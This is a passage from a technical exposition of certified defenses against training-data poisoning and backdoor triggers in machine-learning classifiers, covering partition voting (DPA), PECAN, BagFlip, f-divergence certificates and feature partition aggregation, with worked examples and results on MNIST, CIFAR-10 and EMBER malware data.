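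This check can detect attacks that transfer poorly between models, but not attacks that fool nearly all of them. In the example with ten features, the vote was unanimous before and after the attack. An attacker who knows about the check can also aim for a large majority instead of a narrow one.

The check also works poorly if the models often disagree about ordinary inputs. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 with 50 DPA models, the median certificate of 9 corresponds to a lead of at least 18 votes. Rejecting every image with a smaller lead could exclude up to half of the unaltered test images. A lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms but leave more attacks undetected.

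### What a certificate guarantees for a triggered input

A certificate covers the poisoning in a backdoor attack if the defender computes it at the triggered input x′ instead of the original x. A certificate of size r at x′ guarantees that f(U, x′) = f(T, x′) for every poisoned set U within distance r of T, so the poisoned ensemble gives x′ the same label as an ensemble trained on clean data would.

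The certificate protects the defender only if the ensemble trained on clean data would classify the changed input x′ correctly. Wang and Feizi state the same condition for voting defenses against backdoor attacks, assuming that the trigger would not work if the attacker had not poisoned the training data.

A certificate computed on the original test input does not cover that input after an attacker adds a trigger. Suppose an ensemble of 1,200 models, trained on clean data, votes 900 to 300 for the correct class, which also wins ties. The certificate then covers up to 300 poisoned instances. The trigger alone changes the vote to 650 to 550, which is still correct but reduces the certificate to 50. An attacker who also inserts 51 poisoned instances may be able to change the vote to 599 to 601. Neither the trigger nor the 51 instances would have been enough alone, and the original certificate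 of 300 does not account for the combination. Certified accuracy on an unaltered test set therefore doesn't show how well an ensemble resists backdoor attacks.

In *PECAN*, which presents a joint defense against poisoning and triggers, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) tested DPA against a backdoor attack on malware detection. They used EMBER, whose 600,000 training examples each describe a piece of software by 2,351 features. The attacker set a few important features to particular values in 600 harmless programs, or 0.1 percent of the training examples, without changing their labels, so that the model would learn to treat these values as signs of harmless software. The attacker then gave the same values to malware in the test set.

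The DPA ensemble had 3,000 models. The attack altered 600 examples, and each counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the attack had a size of 1,200. The researchers counted a prediction as certified only if its certificate was at least that large, which requires at least 2,700 models to agree. The table shows the results for malware with one, two or three altered features.

| Features altered | Single undefended network: wrong | DPA: certified but wrong | DPA: certified and correct | DPA: not certified |
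|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.75% | 25.15% | 43.39% | 31.46% |
| 2 | 44.26% | 33.87% | 23.61% | 42.52% |
| 3 | 67.16% | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% |

With three features altered, at least 2,700 models classified the malware as harmless in about a third of cases. By the DPA theorem, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have misclassified the same altered malware, so the poisoning did not cause these certified mistakes. Zhang and colleagues designed the experiment as a backdoor attack, but it therefore also provides evidence about how a partitioned ensemble trained on clean data classifies altered inputs.

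The triggers may not have caused all of these mistakes. On unaltered test files, which included harmless software, DPA made certified but wrong predictions 14 to 16 percent of the time, while the undefended network was wrong about 2 percent of the time. If half of these files were malware and all the certified mistakes were missed malware, DPA would have missed 29 to 31 percent of the malware even without a trigger, which is close to the rates in the table.

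The paper excludes inputs misclassified without the trigger from an attack's success rate, which would rule out this explanation. But the published figures don't seem to follow that definition. They include success rates for unaltered files, which would have to be zero under that definition, and the three DPA results in each row add up to 100 percent, leaving no room for excluded inputs. The experiment shows that DPA can make certified mistakes on many altered inputs, but not how many of those mistakes the alterations caused.

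DPA did much better when the trigger was a small patch on an MNIST image. The attacker added 4-by-4-pixel patches to 0.2 percent of the training images so the model would learn to associate the patches with the digit 0. The same patches on test images fooled an undefended network 84.93 percent of the time. DPA's predictions for these test images were certified and correct in 80.93 percent of cases, and certified but wrong in 0.46 percent.

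A patch in an MNIST image has no obvious connection with the digit 0 until poisoning creates one, so blocking the effect of the poisoning also disables the trigger. The malware attack, however, alters features that were already important for recognizing harmless software, so its trigger may work without any poisoning. A defender who receives a single altered input cannot tell these cases apart by the size of the certificate, because the certificate can be large in both.

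## Certifying poisoned instances and a test-time trigger together

A defense against backdoor attacks has to limit the effect of the poisoned training data and of the altered test input at the same time. Let B(x) be the set of altered inputs that the defender wants to cover, such as all inputs that differ from x in at most three features. A prediction has a joint certificate of size r if

f(U, x′) = f(T, x) for every training set U with |T ⊖ U| ≤ r and every x′ in B(x).

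If B(x) contains only x, the joint certificate is the pointwise certificate. If r is zero, it covers test-time attacks on an ensemble trained on clean data. The joint certificate guarantees the label that a clean ensemble would give the original input x, which a DPA certificate computed at a triggered input x′ does not.

Like a pointwise certificate, a joint certificate computed from poisoned data covers the unknown clean data. Zhang and colleagues prove that this extends to the triggered input, because the number of features in which x and x′ differ is the same whichever one is the starting point. The defender must choose B(x) in advance, and if it allows changes to three features, the guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that changes four.

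### PECAN: verify each model, then vote

PECAN, short for Partitioning data and Ensembling of Certified neurAl Networks, adds a second kind of proof to DPA. It has three steps:

1. Train one network on each of K parts of the data, as in DPA.
2. For each network, run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network gives every input in B(x) the same label as x. If the verifier finds no proof, the network abstains.
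3. Return the label that most networks give x, and calculate the certificate from the votes that have a proof.

PECAN can use any existing verifier, because the verifier doesn't need to take poisoning into account. Most of the experiments use CROWN-IBP, which calculates the range of values that each part of a network could produce for the inputs in B(x). These ranges can be wider than the true ones, so the verifier sometimes fails to prove that a prediction is stable even though no allowed change could alter it. Zhang and colleagues also train the networks with CROWN-IBP, which lets the verifier prove that more of the networks' predictions are stable.

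Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the winning class, N₂ the number of certified votes for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of networks that abstain, whichever class they favor. Let t be 1 if the runner-up wins ties, and 0 otherwise. The paper's formula is

r = ⌊ (N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2 ⌋.

If N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t is negative, the prediction has no certificate. If no network abstains, the formula is the same as DPA's.

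The proof combines the two guarantees:

1. As in DPA, at most r parts differ between T and U.
2. A certified network whose part is unchanged gives x′ the same label as it gave x. Training is repeatable, so it is the same network, and the verifier's proof covers every x′ in B(x).
3. The winner therefore keeps at least N₁ − r votes.
4. The runner-up gets at most N₂ + N₃ + r votes: its own certified votes, those of all the abstaining networks and those of the r networks trained on changed parts.
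5. The winner still wins if N₁ − r ≥ N₂ + N₃ + r + t, which is true for every r up to the value in the formula.

This argument compares the winner with the runner-up only. According to the published proof, no other class could be a better target for the attacker, but this can be false with three or more classes. Suppose 39 networks cast 20 certified votes for class 0, 10 uncertified votes for class 1 and 9 certified votes for class 2. The runner-up is class 1, which has no certified votes, so the formula gives (20 − 0 − 10) / 2 = 5. But a trigger might switch all ten uncertified votes to class 2, giving it 19 votes to class 0's 20. A single poisoned instance could then put class 2 ahead.

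The fix is to apply the formula to every rival and use the smallest result, which is zero here. The error doesn't affect tasks with two classes, such as malware detection, but it could have inflated some of the published certificates for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### How abstentions use up the certificate

In the earlier example with 1,200 models, votes of 700, 300 and 200 gave a DPA certificate of 200 when the winner had the lowest class index. The table shows how that certificate changes in PECAN if the same share of each class's voters abstains.

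| Share abstaining | Certified votes, winner | Certified votes, runner-up | Abstentions | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| 10% | 630 | 270 | 120 | 120 |
| 20% | 560 | 240 | 240 | 40 |
| 25% | 525 | 225 | 300 | 0 |
| 30% | 490 | 210 | 360 | none |

If a quarter of the networks abstain, the trigger could produce a tie at 525 votes each, which the original winner would still win. The prediction is therefore safe from the trigger only if nobody has poisoned the training data. If 30 percent abstain, the trigger might change the prediction even without poisoning.

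Each abstention by one of the winner's voters reduces the certificate by one, because it takes a vote from N₁ and adds one to N₃. One poisoned instance has the same effect, but an abstention does not require the attacker to poison anything. Abstentions among the runner-up's voters do not reduce the certificate, since the worst case already assumes that those votes go to the runner-up. Even a unanimous ensemble has a certificate of zero if half of its networks abstain.

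### BagFlip: adding noise to bagging

PECAN needs a verifier suited to the model. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022) had earlier proposed *BagFlip*, which works with any learning algorithm. It adds random noise to bagging. For each base model, BagFlip draws m training instances at random with replacement and randomly changes some of their features and labels before training. It changes some features of the test input in the same way before the model classifies it. The ensemble returns the most likely label over all this randomness.

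The attacker may change up to s features of a test input, and up to s features of each of r training instances. If the attacker can also change labels, a changed label counts as one of the s features. The attacker cannot insert or delete instances, and is therefore weaker than the one in PECAN.

The noise helps because the model can receive the same input with or without the attack. Suppose an image has only black and white pixels, and each flips with a probability of 20 percent before the model sees it. A black pixel then looks black 80 percent of the time. If the attacker turns it white, it still looks black 20 percent of the time.

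Suppose the winning class gets 95 percent of the votes on noisy copies of the original image. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which also underlies the certificate for bagging, the worst case is that these votes include all the copies in which the pixel looks black, which are 80 percent of the total, and another 15 percent in which it looks white. The attack makes black a quarter as likely and white four times as likely, so the first share falls to 20 percent and the second rises to 60, leaving the winner with at least 80 percent of the votes. Without noise, there would be no guarantee, because the original and attacked images would never look alike.

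Noise can also hide changes to the training data. The certificate for plain bagging assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every subsample containing a poisoned instance. In BagFlip, a poisoned instance with one changed pixel may look just like its clean version after noise is added, so part of the subsample's vote is still safe.

To compute the certificate, BagFlip divides all possible noisy subsamples and test inputs into groups. Each group is defined by two numbers: how many altered instances the subsample contains, and how much more closely the noisy data matches the altered features than the original ones. Everything in a group becomes more or less likely by the same factor when the attack takes place. The calculation then proceeds as it did for the single pixel:

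1. Sort the groups, starting with those that the attack makes least likely.
2. Assign groups to the winner until they account for its share of the votes on the original data.
3. Add up the probabilities of these groups under the attack.
4. In a task with two classes, the prediction is safe if this total is more than half.

A binary search finds the largest number of poisoned instances for which the prediction is safe. The winner's vote share is estimated from a finite number of trained models, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, as in bagging.

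Calculating the probabilities of the groups directly would take exponential time. Zhang and colleagues found a method whose running time grows as d³ + d²m, where d is the number of features. Some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the program stores them as exact fractions. It calculates the certificates for all possible vote shares in advance and looks them up when needed.

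### The two methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER

According to its 2022 abstract, BagFlip is at least as effective as earlier methods against poisoning alone and more effective against backdoor attacks. In the 2023 PECAN paper, Zhang and colleagues compared their two methods, BagFlip and PECAN, on attacks that change one feature in each poisoned instance and one in the test input. They report attack size as the share of training instances modified.

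Like DPA, PECAN has a limit of K/4 modifications. The last column of the table gives this limit as a share of the training set.

| Data | PECAN networks | Training time | Highest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 5.0 hours | 0.25% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 5.9 hours | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 10.5 hours | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.6 hours | 0.025% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.6 hours | 0.05% |
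| EMBER | 200 | 1.3 hours | 0.008% |
| EMBER | 400 | 0.6 hours | 0.017% |

On CIFAR-10 and the EMBER malware data, PECAN had much higher certified accuracy than BagFlip. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the noise that BagFlip adds. BagFlip could flip pixels with a probability of 20 percent on MNIST, but on the other two datasets they had to reduce the probability to 5 percent to keep the models accurate, and so little noise produces only weak certificates. The paper acknowledges that PECAN's certificates on these two datasets are also small. With 400 networks on EMBER, they can cover at most 100 modified files out of 600,000.

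Which method does better on MNIST depends on the base models. When both methods used the same simple networks, PECAN with 3,000 networks had higher certified accuracy at every attack size. When BagFlip used its original convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, PECAN was ahead only for attacks on up to 0.63 percent of the training set, and between 0.98 and 1.63 percent only BagFlip could certify any predictions. With 600 networks, PECAN led up to 0.23 percent, close to its limit of 0.25 percent. Zhang and colleagues believe that BagFlip leads against large attacks mainly because it assumes a weaker attacker, who cannot insert or delete instances.

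The two methods also differ in computing time. BagFlip needed 8 hours to prepare its table of certificates for MNIST, while PECAN computes a certificate in seconds. But PECAN has to verify every network for every test input, which becomes slow with larger networks and more exact verifiers. With the verifier αβ-CROWN, checking a hundred ResNets on a single image from TinyImageNet took 42 minutes. Zhang and colleagues suggest sharing intermediate results between the networks to reduce this time.

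CROWN-IBP also works for other kinds of test-time change. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and report certified accuracy similar to that for a single changed pixel.

### PECAN against backdoored training data

The PECAN paper also reports the malware experiment in which plain partition voting (DPA) made certified mistakes. PECAN used 3,000 networks, as DPA did, and was evaluated at the same attack size. At that size, a PECAN prediction counts as certified only if one of the two classes receives at least 2,700 certified votes.

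| Features altered | Triggered malware: certified but wrong | Triggered malware: certified and correct | Triggered malware: not certified | Unaltered files: certified and correct | Unaltered files: not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.82% | 49.44% | 46.74% | 72.55% | 22.51% |
| 2 | 3.38% | 35.27% | 61.34% | 66.36% | 29.45% |
| 3 | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% | 56.42% |

With three features altered, DPA's predictions were certified but wrong for 33.91 percent of the malware. PECAN reduced this to 2.19 percent, but its predictions were certified and correct for 29.46 percent, compared with 41.89 percent for DPA. With one or two features altered, PECAN did better on both measures. This is possible because PECAN trains its networks with CROWN-IBP, which makes them less sensitive to small changes.

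The paper describes the 2.19 percent as the attack's success rate, but the joint guarantee implies that the attack caused none of these mistakes. The attack stayed within the certified limits, so it could not change these predictions, and an ensemble trained on clean data would also have misclassified the original malware.

For three altered features, most of the abstentions seem to come from verification rather than partitioning. Zhang and colleagues also tested a single CROWN-IBP network trained on all the data, which has no protection against poisoning. It failed to certify 64.49 percent of the triggered malware, almost as high a share as PECAN. But on unaltered files it failed on 32.27 percent, compared with 56.42 percent for PECAN, so the ensemble's stricter requirements made a large difference there.

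A defender who needs an answer for every file can ignore the certificates and use PECAN's most common label. That label was wrong for 25.47 percent of the triggered malware. With Isolation Forest, the best data filter in the comparison, the error rate was 28.74 percent with a standard error of 8.71 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that PECAN is better. On unaltered files, PECAN was 89.15 percent accurate, compared with 94.16 percent for Isolation Forest and 98.37 percent for an undefended network.

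The image experiments used a different verifier, PatchGuard++, designed for triggers that cover a small patch. The attacker added 8-by-8-pixel patches to 0.2 percent of the training images in a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. An undefended network misclassified 95.54 percent of the test images with patches. DPA certified wrong predictions for 6.21 percent of these images and correct ones for 24.60 percent. PECAN, with 100 networks, certified wrong predictions for 0.87 percent and correct ones for 22.86 percent. On images without patches, the two methods performed almost identically, each certifying correct predictions for about 70 percent.

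On MNIST, PECAN's results were identical to DPA's. PatchGuard++ has a setting that controls how readily a network abstains, and Zhang and colleagues chose the value with the largest difference between accuracy and attack success. On MNIST, that value turned PECAN into DPA, so the results provide no evidence about whether PECAN protects against triggers. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose the setting this way.

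### A common framework based on f-divergences

BagFlip's certificate applies to one kind of noise and one kind of attacker, and changing either means deriving a new certificate by hand. The framework that Rose and Oprea published in October 2026 largely automates the derivation. It covers any combination of the four attack budgets they distinguish, but only for an attacker who replaces instances. The defense draws random subsamples and adds noise, and it can use different kinds of noise for features and labels.

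The framework is based on f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The f in the name is a convex function, written h here because f already stands for the classifier, and h(1) must be 0. Let Q be the distribution of the noisy data that a base model receives without an attack, and P the distribution with one. The divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ Q(z) · h( P(z) / Q(z) ),

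where the sum covers every possible observation z. (With continuous noise, it becomes an integral.) If the attack has no effect, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0.

With h(u) = |u − 1| / 2, the divergence is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. With h(u) = max(u − β, 0), for a threshold β of at least 1, it is a hockey-stick divergence, which adds up only the amounts by which P exceeds β times Q. An attack can therefore raise the probability of any event to at most β times its old value, plus the divergence.

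The single pixel from the BagFlip example shows why the choice of divergence matters. The attack changes the probability that the pixel looks black from 0.8 to 0.2, so the total variation distance is 0.6. If the winner has 95 percent of the votes, this distance guarantees that it keeps only 35 percent, which is not enough for a certificate. With β = 4, the hockey-stick divergence is zero, because no observation becomes more than four times as likely. The votes against the winner can then rise from 5 percent to at most 20 percent, so the winner keeps at least 80 percent, the same result as with the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

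*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using f-Divergences* (2020) developed this approach for test-time attacks. It also proved that hockey-stick divergences always suffice for the best certificate that the leading classes' vote shares allow.

To account for poisoning, Rose and Oprea group the subsamples by how many altered instances they contain. They find the largest possible divergence for each group and average these values, weighting each by the probability of drawing a subsample from that group. This average is an upper bound on the divergence for the whole procedure.

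With normally distributed noise, the largest divergence in a group depends on a single number. If a subsample contains j altered instances, each moved by a distance of at most ε, and the trigger moves the test input by at most ε′, this number is

√(j·ε² + ε′²) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A larger trigger and more altered instances therefore both use up the same protection. The defender can compensate with more noise, but only as long as the models can still learn.

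The framework gives the same certificates as BagFlip for every attack that BagFlip covers, but it computes them faster because the computation time depends on the number of features that the attacker may change instead of the total number of features. It also allows combinations that BagFlip excludes. For example, BagFlip can cover changed labels only if labels and features have the same number of possible values, so it can't cover them in a dataset with ten classes and black-and-white pixels.

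Rose and Oprea compared their method with *RAB* (2020), which adds noise to the entire training set without subsampling. The comparison used images of the digits 1 and 7, and each altered training image and the test image could be moved by a distance of at most 1. RAB's certified accuracy became trivial once more than 0.5 percent of the training images were altered. Rose and Oprea's method kept a certified accuracy of more than 45 percent when 2 percent were altered.

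Subsampling explains the difference. Two percent of this training set is 260 images. A method that trains on all 260 has to hide a total distance of about √260, or 16. A subsample of 100 images would contain only two of those 260 on average, for a distance of about 1.4.

Noise on the labels was less useful. When the attacker could also change labels, label noise improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks. On the digits 1 and 7, it extended the certificates to 3.5 percent of the training set. Rose and Oprea point out that each training instance has many features but only one label, so noise on the label destroys much more information.

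Training still takes a lot of computation, as the experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Rose and Oprea also derive a method that needs less computation from *Provable Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026). This method uses DPA's partition and adds noise only to the test input. The defender trains each base model once, on unaltered data, and can use it for any number of inputs. Because the parts come from a hash, the certificate also covers insertions and deletions.

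If r of the K parts contain poison, the hockey-stick divergence is at most

r/K + (1 − r/K) · τ,

where τ is the largest divergence that the trigger alone can cause. In the example with flipped pixels, τ is zero for β = 4. Suppose that 1,200 models give the winner 95 percent of their votes on noisy copies of the input, and that there are only two classes. The votes against the winner can then rise to at most 20 percent plus r/1,200, so the ensemble can withstand up to 359 insertions or deletions together with one changed pixel. DPA's certificate for the same vote split, without a trigger, would be 540. This comparison assumes that the models remain just as accurate when a fifth of the pixels are wrong.

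### What protection from triggers costs

All of these methods trade off accuracy, the amount of poisoning and the size of trigger they can certify against. In PECAN, a larger set B(x) makes each network harder to verify, and each abstention among the winner's voters means the certificate tolerates one fewer poisoned instance. Training networks to be easier to verify also reduces their accuracy. In the noise-based methods, covering a larger trigger requires more noise, which makes the unaltered data harder to learn from and classify.

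On EMBER, PECAN's certified accuracy on unaltered files fell from 72.55 to 42.44 percent as the trigger grew from one altered feature to three, out of 2,351. The three experiments used different poisoned training sets and training schedules, so trigger size may not explain the whole decline.

Some of these figures are also lower than a classifier that always gives the same answer would achieve. If half of the files are malware, labeling every file as malware gives a certified accuracy of 50 percent against any attack. A constant answer would also beat the 45 percent on the digits 1 and 7, since the two digits are about equally common. The certified predictions can still be useful, because a correct certificate identifies an input on which the attack cannot have changed the answer. A constant classifier's predictions have certificates too, but they don't help distinguish malware from harmless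 software.

A defender also needs a plan for inputs without a certificate. An attacker who cannot change a certified label may still be able to make PECAN abstain, and Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers could do this to make the system unusable. They suggest passing such inputs to a person or a fallback system. In the experiment with three altered features, that would have meant reviewing more than half of the unaltered files.

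## Partitioning features instead of instances

DPA, BagFlip and PECAN all limit how many training instances an attacker can poison. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) instead limits how many features an attacker can change. Its method, Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA), gives each base model its own features, so a changed feature can affect only one vote, whether the change is in the training data, the test input or both.

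### Columns instead of rows

A training set can be written as a table with one row for each instance, one column for each feature, and a final column for the labels. DPA divides the rows among the base models, while FPA divides the feature columns. Each FPA model trains on every row and label but uses only its own feature columns, both in training and on test inputs.

With 60 models on MNIST, each DPA model would train on all 784 pixels of about 1,000 images, while each FPA model trains on about 13 pixels from each of the 60,000 images.

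### The theorem and its proof

The certificate r has the same formula as in DPA: half the vote gap, with one extra vote for a rival that wins ties, rounded down. Let A be the set of features that the attacker changes in the training data, in any number of instances, and A′ the set of features that the attacker changes in the test input. If the labels stay the same and nobody inserts or deletes instances, the theorem states that

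f(U, x′) = f(T, x) whenever |A ∪ A′| ≤ r.

Because the changed features are counted as a union, a feature changed in both the training data and the test input counts once. An attacker who changes features 3 and 8 in the training data and features 8 and 20 in the test input is counted as changing three features.

The proof is close to DPA's:

1. Each feature belongs to one base model, so r changed features reach at most r models. A feature changed in both the training data and the test input reaches the same model both times.
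2. Every other model trains on the same values and labels as before and reads the same values in the test input. Training is repeatable, so these models vote as before.
3. Each changed vote narrows the gap by at most two. By the definition of r, the original winner still wins after r changes.

The attacker can set the changed features to any values in every training instance. As in DPA, the certificate cannot exceed K/2. Since K cannot exceed the number of features, collecting more instances doesn't raise this limit.

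The columns must also stay separate during preprocessing. If the defender deletes every row with a missing value, an attacker who blanks out one column can remove rows from every model's training data. A feature extractor that takes the whole image as input causes a similar problem, because one changed pixel can alter all its outputs. FPA's models therefore can't share an extractor as SS-DPA's do, although each could apply one to its own pixels.

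Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest using validation data to compare ways of dividing the features, and they say this data doesn't have to be clean. The certificate treats the chosen division as fixed, so it doesn't cover an attack that influences this choice.

### The ten-feature example with one model per feature

In the earlier example, ten features each matched the label, but all 1,200 DPA models used the first one, so changing it reversed a unanimous vote. The defender could instead train ten models, each on one of these features, and leave out the features unrelated to the label. The prediction for a test input of class 0, which wins ties, would then be certified against changes to up to five features.

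| Features changed in the test input | Votes for class 0 | Votes for class 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The earlier attack now changes one vote out of ten, and poisoning the same feature also changes only one. If the attacker reverses the first feature in every training instance, the first model learns the opposite rule and votes for class 1, but the other nine outvote it.

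### What one inserted instance can do

Every FPA model trains on every instance, so a single inserted instance can affect all K votes. Suppose each model finds the training instance with the closest value in its own column and copies that instance's label. An attacker can insert a copy of the test input with the wrong label. The copy matches in every column, so every model gives the wrong answer unless other instances match equally well.

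FPA therefore has no certificate against even one inserted or deleted instance. It doesn't cover rewriting an existing instance either, because that can change every column at once. It also doesn't cover a faint change to every pixel of a test image, since the certificate depends on how many features change, not on how much each one changes. Papernot and colleagues used this kind of attack on models trained on separate MNIST images.

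### Changed labels

The main theorem also assumes unchanged labels, because all the models share them. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose two extensions for an attacker who can flip labels as well as change features. In both, the certificate covers any combination of changed features and flipped labels whose total is at most r.

One extension divides the rows as well as the columns, so that only one model trains on each label. Most of the data then goes unused. With 25 models on CIFAR-10, each would get about 41 pixels from each of 2,000 images, and together they would use only 4 percent of the values in the table.

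The other extension divides only the columns and the labels. Each model trains on its own pixels from all 50,000 images but has labels for only 2,000 of the images, and learns from the rest without labels, as in SS-DPA. Hammoudeh and Lowd report no experiments with either extension and expect the better choice to depend on the task and the learning method.

The published proof for both has a gap because it assigns each row or label to a model by a function of the instance's own features and label. An attacker who alters one feature in every instance could move instances between models throughout the table and change every vote. A flipped label could also move an instance from one model to another, which affects two votes instead of one.

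Assigning instances by row number removes the gap. This attacker cannot insert, delete or reorder rows, so each row stays with the same model even if its contents change.

### A compromised sensor

Suppose 21 sensors monitor a machine, and a classifier uses their readings to predict whether the machine is about to fail. Each sensor supplies one column of the data and has its own base model. If the models vote 16 to 5, the prediction is certified against corruption of up to five sensors.

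An attacker who has controlled one sensor since data collection began can poison every training instance and alter every later test input, but under FPA this counts as one changed feature.

DPA would count this attack as up to 2n insertions and deletions. Even with one instance per model, a DPA certificate cannot exceed n/2, so it cannot cover the attack. Adding a test-time defense wouldn't help, because its guarantee applies to a model that has already been trained, and the attacker has altered the training data.

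If one sensor supplies several columns, the defender can give them all to the same model. The certificate then counts compromised sensors instead of features. The same approach works for any table whose columns come from different organizations.

The next table shows how each method counts various attacks.

| Attack | DPA (rows) | FPA (columns) |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one instance | 1 | not covered |
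| Flip one label | 2 | not covered by the main theorem |
| Change one feature in every training instance | up to 2n | 1 |
| Change one feature in the test input | not covered | 1 |
| Change the same feature in every training instance and in the test input | not covered | 1 |

Neither certificate implies the other, because an attacker can change every column of one row or one column of every row. PECAN covers inserted instances together with a changed test input, but it limits the number of poisoned instances, so it doesn't cover the compromised sensor.

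Hammoudeh and Lowd describe FPA as the first defense with substantial guarantees against poisoning, test-time and backdoor attacks together. They name RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set, as the only earlier attempt. However, BagFlip already covered poisoned data combined with a trigger in 2022. FPA's distinctive advantage is that it sets no limit on the number of poisoned instances.

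### Randomized ablation

Hammoudeh and Lowd mainly compared FPA with randomized ablation, the test-time defense that takes a vote over partly hidden copies of the input. Randomized ablation trains a single network on images with most of their pixels hidden, then uses it to classify up to 100,000 copies of each test image. If each copy of a CIFAR-10 image keeps 15 of its 1,024 pixels, changing ten pixels affects only about 14 percent of the copies.

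The certificate from randomized ablation holds with a chosen level of confidence, because it depends on a random sample of copies, and it covers only changes to the test input. FPA's certificate is deterministic and also covers changes to the training features, so it offers more protection than a randomized ablation certificate of the same size.

The comparison used two image datasets and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. The Weather task is to predict a temperature to within 3°C from features such as date and location, and the Ames task is to predict a house price to within 15 percent.

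These two tasks require a number instead of a class, so the ensemble returns the median of its models' predictions. The median can exceed a limit only if more than half of the models exceed it. Each model in effect votes on whether the answer is above or below the limit, so the usual certificate applies. The defender calculates it for the upper and lower limits and takes the smaller result.

The table compares each method at the setting that gives it the largest median certificate. The ablation results use the improved analysis from *Almost Tight ℓ0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2022).

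| Data | Features | Ablation: median | Ablation: accuracy | FPA: median | FPA: accuracy | Single undefended model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 10 | 64.7% | 13 | 62.4% | 95.4% |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 93.1% | 12 | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| Weather | 128 | 1 | 75.2% | 4 | 76.1% | 92.6% |
| Ames | 352 | 1 | 67.2% | 3 | 65.5% | 88.1% |

FPA had a larger median certificate than ablation on all four datasets, but was clearly less accurate on MNIST. A defender can use fewer FPA models to get higher accuracy and a smaller certificate. FPA can be more accurate than ablation on every dataset with a median certificate at least as large. Its accuracy was then 75.0 percent on CIFAR-10, 96.1 percent on MNIST, 85.3 percent on Weather and 84.6 percent on Ames.

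Part of FPA's lead comes from choices other than partitioning the features. Its image results use a run-off between the two leading classes. With an ordinary vote, FPA's median was 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, which put it behind ablation on MNIST. On the two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames, FPA used boosted decision trees, while ablation had to use linear models because decision trees don't work with its random hiding of features. When FPA also used linear models, its medians fell to 3 on Weather and 2 on Ames, still larger than ablation's.

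Certification was much faster with FPA than with ablation because FPA needs one prediction from each model, while ablation needs 100,000 from a single network. For one CIFAR-10 image, FPA took an average of 7.3 milliseconds with 115 models, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation. On Weather, FPA was more than 3,000 times faster.

Training the 115 FPA models on CIFAR-10 images took 17.4 hours on one desktop computer, compared with 1.7 hours for an ablation network, although the FPA models can train in parallel. On Weather, training FPA's 31 sets of decision trees took less than five minutes, while ablation took almost an hour and a half.

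### How much of an image the certificates cover

The certificate of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 is about 1.3 percent of the image. As with DPA, adding models raises the largest possible certificate but weakens each model. With 5 models, accuracy was 91.8 percent and the median certificate was 2, the largest possible with five votes. With 250 models, accuracy was 53.5 percent and the median certificate was only 5, although the largest possible was 125.

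Defenses designed for a particular kind of test-time change can reach higher certified accuracy than FPA against that change. When an attacker could overwrite one 5-by-5-pixel square of a CIFAR-10 image, FPA's certified accuracy was 41 percent, while the specialized defense BagCert reached 60 percent. But FPA's guarantee doesn't require the changed pixels to be next to each other, and it still holds if the attacker changes the same pixels in all 50,000 training images.

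Hammoudeh and Lowd count this as protection against 1.25 million changed pixels. They calculate that RAB's largest reported certificate on CIFAR-10 covers the equivalent of at most three completely changed pixels. But RAB is meant for faint changes spread over many pixels, which FPA doesn't cover.

### When one feature carries most of the information

FPA works best when many separate groups of features each contain enough information to predict the label. If one feature carries nearly all the information, only one model can use it, and the others may outvote that model.

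Suppose only the first of the ten features in the example matches the label, and the other nine are random. A single model trained on all ten features would always be right. In FPA, the first model is always right, but the other nine vote at random. If both classes are equally common, the ensemble is right only about 62 percent of the time.

No other way of dividing the features would solve this problem. Two inputs that differ only in the first feature have different correct labels, so a classifier that is always right must change its answer when that feature changes. A certificate against even one changed feature would guarantee that its answer stays the same. A classifier can be both highly accurate and robust to changed features only if the features contain redundant information.

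Dividing the columns can also separate features that are useful only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature alone gives any information about the label, so two models with one feature each do no better than chance, while a model with both can always be right.

Neighboring pixels in an image are usually similar, so Hammoudeh and Lowd give each model pixels spaced evenly across the image. With 25 models on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary vote, this division certified 53.0 percent of images against eight changed pixels, compared with 42.5 percent for a random division. Giving each model a solid block of pixels did much worse than either, because the pixels within a block are similar and many blocks miss the center of the image.

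Spacing each model's pixels evenly can go wrong if the number of models is a multiple of the image's width. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so with 32 models, each would get a single vertical line of pixels.

The spacing also helps explain how FPA compares with ablation, which keeps random pixels. With 115 models, a random division and an ordinary vote, FPA certified 49.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images against ten changed pixels, while ablation at its best setting certified at least half. FPA's larger certificates on CIFAR-10 therefore seem to come mainly from the even spacing and the run-off.

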